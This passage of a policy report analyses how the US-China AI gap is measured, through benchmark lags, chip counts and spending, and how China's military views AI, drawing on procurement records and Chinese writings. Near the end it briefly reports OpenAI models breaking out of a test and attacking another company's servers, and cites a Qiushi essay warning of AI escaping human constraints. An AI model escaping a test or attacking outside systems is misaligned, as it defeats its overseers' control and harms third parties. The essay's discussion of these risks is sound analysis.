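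So far the evidence for this covers only a small part of what Biddle means by skill. Picking a sensible combination of aircraft and jammers does not show that a tool can keep an infantry company moving under fire or tell when a subordinate's report is wrong. The Minab strike also illustrates that using AI well is itself a skill, because the staff needed to know when to distrust a recommendation and to have the time and authority to stop it.

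AI therefore probably makes a force stronger, modestly in staff work and more so in the accuracy of some weapons. The evidence does not support a single multiplier for a whole army, let alone one in the hundreds. If Biddle is even partly right, an estimate of how much AI strengthens a rival must also account for how well the rival's troops are trained and how well one's own troops have learned to hide.

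## How is the gap between the United States and China measured, and how large is it?

Estimates published in the second half of 2026 put China's best AI models anywhere from a couple of weeks to nine months behind the best American ones. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. These figures can both be right, because a country can come close to a rival's best model with far fewer chips. But people can choose whichever figure supports their claim that the race is nearly lost or safely won. None of these figures measures how much AI either country's armed forces use.

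### How a lag in months is calculated

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is usually measured as a lag in months. Evaluators give many models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with checkable answers, and combine the results into one score per model. The lag is the time since the best American model had the same score as China's best model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured the gap as a time lag for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the lag reached 14 months. In data up to December 2025, the smallest lag was four months and the average was seven.

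A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, even though almost nothing has changed overnight in either country's laboratories. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, combines many tests into one score using a method from school exams. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each problem as an exam question. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every problem, so that the chance of a model solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI then rescales the scores so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds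 of solving a given problem by ten.

In CAISI's tests of spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given problem. The difference affects success rates much more on hard problems than on easy ones. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, but if DeepSeek's model has a 97% chance, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by only about three percentage points.

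A percentage gap therefore means little without knowing which tests it came from and how hard they were. On one competition mathematics test, CAISI found DeepSeek's model at 97% and GPT-5.5 at 100%. On a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another computer language, the scores were 44% and 78%. An average of mostly easy tests would show the two countries almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index, published in April, put the best models of the two countries 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at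 around 3%. It would be a mistake to read these figures as one series.

### How far behind are China's models?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only two months. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included private tests, which developers can't train their models to pass. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, but its staff reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model properly.

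CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Z.ai, a company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had released GLM-5.2 in June as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. CAISI judged it about equal to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking and other cyber tasks, it matched a model from February 2026, a lag of four months. A model's lag can therefore vary by task, and a planner should care most about the lag on the task at hand.

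On 16 July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites, and that it undercut the American estimate that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

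The same model had very different results in tests of hacking, a skill more relevant to a defence ministry than building attractive web pages. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, compares it with leading American models. One test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The most capable American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers called their results preliminary.

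In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated how far Kimi K3 lags behind the US frontier on two indexes. The lag was about a month and a half on an index that gives a lot of weight to short coding and office tasks, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months on Epoch AI's broader index. The second figure is close to the average lag of four months that Epoch AI has found since January 2026 between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

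The newest estimate is less favourable to China. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The year's evidence on general ability probably best supports a range of four to nine months. The estimate of a couple of weeks reflects a strong release's results on the tests where it did best.

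All these lags are backward-looking, because they give the age of the American model that China has just matched. A planner usually wants to know how long China will take to match what the United States has today, which requires a forecast, as the blogger scaling01 points out. Scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, in about March 2027. That would be 11 months after its release, roughly double the backward-looking lag on the same index. The two numbers differ when the leader has recently made a large jump, because the follower has only matched the leader's level before the jump and still has to cover all of it.

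### Counting chips

Analysts measure the compute gap by counting the AI chips each country has. Because chips differ in power, they convert the count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip from 2022) that would do the same work. They can estimate the count from lists of data centres, from sales and customs records, or from how much people use AI.

The most direct way to measure the gap is to list each country's data centres, but this method also misses the most. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power it counted and China had 15%, but its list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The location of a data centre also doesn't show who uses it, because companies rent computing power over the internet. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, used Epoch's data on such centres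 and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

Sales and customs records cover more ground. On 27 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the group estimated that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is where the ratio of seven to one comes from. Other estimates differ partly because they count different things:

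- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This leaves out smuggled chips.
- China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. This includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The newsletter gave a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

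Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that one American company, OpenAI, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, well over half of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China.

Smuggled and rented chips are the least certain parts of these totals. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. Rented compute is even harder to estimate because cloud companies don't publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute from all sources.

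ChinaTalk published a second estimate of this kind, which worked backwards from demand for AI in China to the number of chips needed to meet it. The result depends on the share of installed chips in use at any moment, which is another unknown. The estimate used an assumed share of 20%, with a plausible range of 10% to 30%, and each percentage point changed the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents.

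Even with these uncertainties, the American lead in compute is large. Epoch reported in November 2026 that a big Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Converting the seven-to-one American lead in computing power into months makes it easier to compare with the six-month lag in models. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If China's total grew that fast, it would reach today's American level in about 17 months. If it only doubled each year, it would need almost three years. The compute gap is therefore wider than the model gap, though by less than the raw ratio suggests. Both estimates assume that the American total stays fixed, but it will grow.

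### Spending

Spending figures are hard to interpret. Caixin Global reports the AI Index's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment in AI, while JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Investment counts the money investors put into companies, and spending counts what companies pay out, so two very different figures can both be correct.

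American and Chinese spending on AI is hard to compare. A count of private investment leaves out money from the Chinese state, which pays for much of the country's technology. A Chinese company may also pay less than an American one for engineers and electricity, but more for a smuggled chip. Spending is also a poor measure of results, because an army that paid twice as much for the same software would look twice as strong.

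Revenue is somewhat more informative, because it shows that customers found the product worth buying. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. However, Chinese models are often cheap or free, which lowers revenue without lowering use.

### What American intelligence has published

Intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted messages, agents and satellite pictures, so their estimates could be better than those of outside researchers, but the versions they publish contain almost no numbers. In its annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). These statements give China's rank and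 its goal, but not the size of the gap.

In its annual report on China, released in December 2025, the Pentagon said that Chinese progress on large language models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. Officials listed uses such as writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and tailoring propaganda. They also described how China's armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities. But the finding was about a year old when the report appeared, and most estimates put the gap at less than that.

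The rivalry looks close or wide depending on the measure:

| Measure | China compared with the United States | Date | Maker or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a model ranking | Around 3% behind | October 2026 | China Daily |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind | July 2026 | CAISI |
| General ability, high estimate | Up to 9 months behind | November 2026 | Ahmed |
| Full control in hacking tests, Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 cases, against 20 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI |
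| AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 10% of the world total, against 72% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| AI revenue, six leading firms | About a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| US intelligence judgement | "Most capable competitor", no figure | March 2026 | The Cipher Brief |

### What stays hidden

Public tests cover only the models that companies release. The blogger scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any outside organisation could. The general public got a related model in June. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back even stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared, which would make the true gap wider than the tests showed.

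Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models that aren't publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it appears. JPMorganChase concluded that the gap between models is narrower than benchmarks suggest, while scaling01 argued that it is wider. Both arguments are reasonable, which shows how little outsiders can say about unreleased models.

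There are also no public scores for military versions of commercial models, which armed forces can adapt using secret data and run on closed networks. Nobody publishes a count of how much military units use AI either, so there is no figure for the fielding gap. Access to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil doesn't show that a unit relies on it. A useful measure would have to record things like the share of brigade staffs that used AI in their last exercise and how often its answers changed a decision. Chinese procurement records give a partial view of one side, but a contract to buy software doesn't show that trained units use it.

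Comparisons of model quality leave out speed of deployment and access to operational data, which may be their most important omission. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, argued in The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, these two factors matter more than a few months of difference in quality. If he is right, the gap in model quality is the least important one, although it is measured most precisely.

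### Net assessment

American defence planners have an older method, net assessment, for comparisons that no single number can settle. It compares two rivals' whole military systems, including their weaknesses, over a long period. Analysts look at how each side trains, what it spends, what it fears and how its forces would perform against the specific forces they would face. They try to find lasting advantages and often leave policy recommendations to others.

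A net assessor studying military AI might start from a war over Taiwan. They would count chips, but also consider whether the data links would survive the first week, which headquarters had practised with the software, and what would happen to both countries' chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. The assessor would also look for mismatches between the two sides' strengths. Hasik, for example, argued that better precision weapons could favour China even if both sides had them.

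The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, set up in 1973, compared American military strength with that of rivals. Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. Its studies were mostly secret and looked decades ahead, and supporters valued it because it had no weapons programme to defend. Critics thought it produced too little of practical use for its budget, and some in Congress questioned its contracts. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed and its staff moved to other jobs, and asked for a plan to rebuild it to match his priorities.

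The closest public equivalent for AI may be JPMorganChase's study of May 2026, although the bank wrote it for its clients. It compares the two countries on policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, society and military use. It found that the United States has a meaningful but fragile lead overall, that hardware is its clearest strength, and that energy is a growing strength for China. The ratings are judgements, as is normal in net assessment, so another team with the same facts could reach a different verdict.

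### The missile gap

The United States has badly misjudged a technological rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans concluded that they were behind in missiles and that the gap would soon be enormous.

In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop forecast 1,000 Soviet missiles against 70 American ones by 1961. These forecasts were based mainly on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership wanted as many as possible. Analysts had little direct evidence of what the factories were doing. American U-2 spy planes had photographed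 only part of the country, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

Many people had reasons to believe the high numbers. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and its estimates of the Soviet force were higher than those of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. Missile manufacturers stood to gain contracts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too, because his boasts about mass-producing missiles made his country look stronger than it was. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not reveal the secret photographs that led him to doubt it.

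Satellite photographs showed that the missile gap was in America's favour. In August 1960 a capsule from the secret Corona programme brought back film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts searched this and later film for the railway lines and large launch sites that Soviet missiles needed. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September it was 10 to 25, and later evidence suggests that only about four were operational outside the test range. The Soviets had decided to build few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. The United States had dozens of missiles by then.

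Kennedy's administration had already expanded the missile programme before the correction, and the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### Is AI another missile gap?

Some of the conditions are the same. People with a stake in the answer produce or repeat many of the numbers. An American official who wants a larger budget has reason to stress how close China is, and a Chinese company gains customers if people think it has caught up. DeepSeek's choice of favourable tests was much milder than Khrushchev's boasting, but it also made the gap look smaller to outsiders. In both cases, the forecasts depend on guesses about what a rival will do with its factories.

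Estimates of the model gap, however, rest on far better evidence than Alsop had. No American could test a Soviet missile in 1960, but anyone with enough computers can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it. The missile estimates of the late 1950s were wrong by a factor of about twenty or more, and it's hard to see how CAISI could be that wrong about a model it has run on its own machines.

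Hidden AI systems are harder to find than Soviet missiles were. A first-generation Soviet missile needed a launch site that a camera could see from orbit. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the pictures don't show who is using the chips, and a model's parameters fit on a few storage drives. Assessments also go out of date faster. Photographs from the Corona satellites stayed useful for months. Eight days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 in the government testers' hacking tests.

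American forecasts have also underestimated rivals, so the missile gap doesn't show that warnings about a rival are usually exaggerated. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviets tested one that August. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts made during the 1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, had repeatedly underestimated the future Soviet missile force, which had overtaken the American one in numbers by about 1970. According to JPMorganChase, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 revealed a much narrower gap in AI than many Americans had expected. They had underestimated China partly because they believed that it could copy but not innovate.

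Analysts in 1958 assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could, and later analysts underestimated how many it would build. Better photographs corrected the count of existing missiles but could not show what Soviet leaders would decide to build next. Forecasts of when China will match today's best American model have the same limit, because the date depends on how much Chinese leaders choose to spend and how they allocate their chips.

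## How does China's military see the gap?

Most of the Chinese defence experts who wrote about obstacles to military AI in the early 2020s thought the United States was ahead. Many also thought AI was China's best chance of overtaking American forces. These beliefs are consistent, because a country that is behind in the current kind of warfare has good reason to hope that warfare will change.

### The third stage of modernisation

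Chinese doctrine divides the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation equips the PLA with modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatisation connects these with networks, sensors and data. Intelligentisation adds AI, which is supposed to interpret the data, speed up decisions and control more of the weapons. This third stage prepares the PLA for what is called intelligentised warfare.

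Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, uses official texts to trace the PLA's three stages of modernisation: mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should basically complete the first stage and make progress on the second by 2020. He also called for faster intelligentisation, so the third stage began before the second was finished. The five-year plan of 2021 told the armed forces to pursue all three together. But the PLA has never published official guidance on how to fight an intelligentised war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are deliberately vague.

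The PLA is clearer about what AI should help it do. Its theorists describe modern war as a contest between systems, in which the winner paralyses the enemy by hitting the parts the rest depends on, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cites Pentagon reports that describe this idea, known as "system destruction", as probably the main theory behind China's way of war. The reports also describe a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find and strike the enemy's weak points.

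Suppose ten warships get their targets from two relay aircraft. Sinking all ten might take dozens of missiles, but shooting down the two aircraft would leave the ships unable to detect targets far beyond the horizon. An attacker who can identify those aircraft quickly gets much more from each missile. The plan fails if the ships have a third source of data that the attacker missed, so it depends on an accurate and current picture of the enemy's network. Theorists expect AI to supply that picture.

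### Overtaking on the curve

In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then a senior official for military science, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where the leading car is easier to pass on a bend than on a straight road. Catching up directly would mean trying to match American submarines, aircraft carriers and decades of combat experience one by one. If AI changes what wins wars, a lead in the older systems may matter less. American planners reasoned similarly when they used precision weapons to offset larger Soviet forces.

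In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, examined the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on uncrewed weapons, 14 on influencing how people think and 10 on understanding the battlefield. Some contributors expected AI to take over command in steps. At first a language model would help a commander find similar battles in history. Later it would write whole operational plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat.

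Takagi sums up the ambition with a phrase from these articles, that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One contributor suggested that some of the PLA's present problems might disappear without being solved if war changes enough, just as the horse manure that piled up in London's streets in the early twentieth century disappeared when cars replaced horses.

The problem the PLA would most like to solve is its lack of combat experience, since China has not fought a war in over four decades. A contributor to *PLA Daily* found hope in AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and then beat an earlier program that had studied human games. The contributor's hope was that AI might likewise learn to fight without studying human wars. However, the rules of Go are fixed and complete, and every game has a clear winner, while a simulated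 war contains only what its designers put in. If they are wrong about how fast ships run out of missiles, or about when a government gives in, the program will learn their mistake, and playing more simulated wars will reinforce it.

### What the PLA has asked companies for

Some officers set out their hopes in theory articles, but purchasing documents show what units were prepared to pay for. Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University collected more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In each request, a military unit describes a product it wants and invites companies to bid.

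The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick these documents from a larger set, and the model also translated them into English. They read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals. They defined AI broadly, including data collection and hardware that might support AI. The first study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later studies.

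Several requests were for software to help commanders make decisions. One unit wanted to use news and other public sources to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and others wanted software to help choose targets. Probasco and colleagues think such tools matter especially to the PLA because its leaders distrust the judgement of their own officers. Another common aim was data fusion, or combining the output of different sensors into one picture. For example, a radar may detect a ship without identifying it, and a satellite photograph may identify it an hour too late. Software that matches the two can show a missile crew what the ship is and where it is now.

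Many of the requests concerned areas where the United States is strong. Units asked for algorithms to recognise submarines from underwater sound, predict the water temperatures that affect sonar, and track satellites more precisely. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for a library of source material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes.

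Many contracts were small and due within three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply and expected some to fail. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but they could not see secret purchases. They also did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a camera detects, so a request for "target detection" may have nothing to do with weapons. Outsiders can't easily check the researchers' interpretations, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers don't cite them individually.

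A request is good evidence that some unit wanted a capability, but weak evidence that it now has one. If one request in ten led to a system that troops use, 9,000 requests would mean 900 systems, and if one in a hundred did, they would mean 90. A request can even be a sign of weakness, since armies rarely ask for things they already have enough of. Probasco and colleagues say they could not measure adoption, so their study shows a lot about China's priorities but very little about the fielding gap. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, also concludes that adoption across the PLA as a whole cannot be measured, because reliable information is lacking.

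### How civilian AI reaches the military

Through a policy called military-civil fusion, Chinese leaders want civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentisation themselves, which helps explain why the Pentagon found the PLA drawing on civilian companies and universities.

This can happen in several ways. A company may answer a public request, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes so many requests partly to reach firms that have never worked for it. A university may develop something with obvious military uses, as Harbin Engineering University did with an autonomous submersible. Researchers may also adapt a public model without its developer's involvement. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes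 university-affiliated researchers who use DeepSeek's open-weight models to turn raw intelligence into assessments and warnings for commanders.

Military-civil fusion is important to the American case for restrictions. If technology moves easily from a Chinese company to the PLA, knowing that a chip's buyer is civilian gives an American official little reassurance. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for DeepSeek models trained on American hardware. They concluded that looser export controls would make the PLA's work easier.

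The policy is less complete than its name can suggest, however. It was originally meant to connect an isolated defence industry to the rest of the economy, roughly as in the United States, where the Pentagon also relies on commercial models. Chinese law requires companies to help with national security, which gives the state more power than an ordinary customer has. But many of the PLA's requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the start-ups it might want most.

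### The weaknesses Chinese authors describe

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Researchers from Tsinghua University, one of China's best, described the country's military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick thinks they may be exaggerating, but most of the experts agreed that the United States was ahead, even as American officials were warning that China might overtake it.

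The most basic complaint was about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that sailors and officers still recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitised it. The services also had trouble sharing the data they had. Exercises produce data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even in a war, good data would be hard to get, because the enemy uses decoys and camouflage and nobody can be sure afterwards what each sensor really detected. Software trained on well-labelled peacetime examples may then fail in combat.

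Other writers doubted that the networks would hold up. Drones produce more video than many military links can carry, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Information often stays on the aircraft or ship that collected it. This is a serious problem for a doctrine that treats war as a contest between connected systems, because a missile crew can't use analysis that doesn't reach it, however quickly it was done.

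Some authors wrote that developers were building equipment in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards, so systems might not work together. Testing was expensive, and no set of tests could cover every situation in a war. Many authors also distrusted AI that can't explain its recommendations, and feared it might hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war by mistake. American officers have similar worries about their own systems.

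These articles have limits as evidence. Most of their authors had no access to the PLA's most secret work, and those who did could not write about it. Censorship may have removed sharper criticism, which would make the PLA look better than it is, but a researcher who wants money for sensors has a reason to say that China's sensors are poor. Nearly all of the articles also appeared before ChatGPT. Chinese AI models have improved greatly since then, but a navy with better models still has to digitise its paper records and protect its data links from jamming.

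Command may be harder to fix than any of these. The party controls the armed forces partly through political officers, and its leaders have long doubted the ability of PLA commanders. One response is to train commanders better and let them decide more for themselves, and another is to have AI make the judgements and keep control at the top. Nouwens suggests that corruption among senior officers could push the leadership to use AI to reduce its reliance on disloyal officers. If Stephen Biddle is right that armies survive modern firepower because junior leaders make independent decisions, centralising decisions could weaken the PLA, especially once an enemy starts cutting its communications. Nouwens reports that PLA researchers regard AI command as a distant goal and see political risk, unreliable data and a shortage of talent as obstacles.

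### Does the PLA expect too much of AI?

Some American experts argue that Chinese theorists overestimate AI and overlook its vulnerabilities. The Indian commentary from Takshashila similarly argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience and immature doctrine, which may hide problems in training and in cooperation between the services.

Takagi's reading of *PLA Daily* supports only part of this criticism. Its contributors wrote at length about weapons that escape control, biased training data, poisoned data and accidental escalation. Several insisted that people would remain decisive in war. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well and is betting on AI anyway, because it expects future systems to do things that present ones can't.

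Some of the reasoning behind the bet was poor. One article noted that AI had outscored 90% of candidates in an American law exam and concluded that it could surpass most commanders. But exam questions are complete and honest, whereas commanders must act on incomplete information while an enemy tries to deceive them. Some of the doubts are also out of date, because they were about the chatbots of 2023.

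Historical examples support both sides. Takagi recalls the theorists of the 1920s who thought that bombing cities could win a war by itself. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. But in the 1920s German officers were also working out how to use tanks, which were still primitive. In 1940 they defeated France, which had more tanks and better ones. So an army can be wrong about what a technology does today and still gain from thinking about it early, provided it also trains its troops to use it.

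### How China reads the chip controls, and what it restricts itself

Chinese officials and party writers describe American export controls as an attempt to hold China back in the name of security. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) complains that "certain countries" have repeatedly imposed unilateral controls and split the world's AI industry. The essay blames them for widening the divide between rich and poor countries and for destroying the trust needed for cooperation on military AI. It does not discuss the American argument that advanced chips would strengthen the PLA, though the PLA's own requests for such chips give that argument some support.

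Chinese engineers had concluded before the main American controls of October 2022 that the state should fund Chinese semiconductors and materials. One author Bresnick read, a leader of China's sensor industry association, reported fears that it would be "impossible" to get the best technology from developed countries. For people who already thought this way, the controls confirmed that depending on foreign suppliers was dangerous.

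On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the party-run Global Times, the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict exports of other technologies, including designs for AI chips with stacked components. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that deploying a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not. The list is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)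 reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared.

Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the ministries justified the draft on grounds of national security, including the risk of "misuse and abuse". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the controls would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. American officials could have said nearly the same thing, since both governments assume that some AI technology would strengthen a rival, that they can't get it back once it leaves the country, and that the state should decide who gets it. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country, but a routine revision can also help a state compete with a rival.

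The United States restricts a physical product that China needs in large numbers, so its controls could limit how much AI China can train and run. China's draft, by contrast, mostly protects knowledge, and it exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Since China's leading models are mostly open-weight, an American company could still download most of the ones it might want. The ban on exporting defence agents is the kind of secrecy any armed force would want. The draft shows that Chinese officials accept restricting technology for security, but it gives no sign that they expect this to slow American AI much.

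### The warning in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan's essay, dated 16 November 2026, attracted attention abroad for a different passage, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

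The essay also warns that intelligent command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Contributors to *PLA Daily* had presented faster decisions as one of AI's great benefits. Qing Yuan calls for keeping AI under human control but does not ask the PLA to stop or slow down. The essay also calls for a long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons and suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health.

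*Qiushi* is one of the most authoritative publications in China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The journal's website reprinted it eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests the editors stood by it. The site had published a related commentary in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked another company's servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) called loss of control a real risk but blamed the incident partly on American neglect of safety.

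Publication shows that party editors consider the danger respectable enough to discuss in these terms. It doesn't show that Xi or the PLA's commanders share the fear, or that anyone has changed an order or a budget because of it. Qing Yuan quotes Xi on keeping AI safe and controllable, but doesn't attribute the sentence about human survival to anyone. Some readers take that sentence as the journal's own view.

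Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders also wanted to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government published only a brief account, which jacquesthibs notes adds little. A PLA rule barring commanders from handing certain decisions to AI would be firmer evidence of a change in policy, as would purchasing requests that require a person to approve each strike.

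## Can a lead in AI models become a lead in war?

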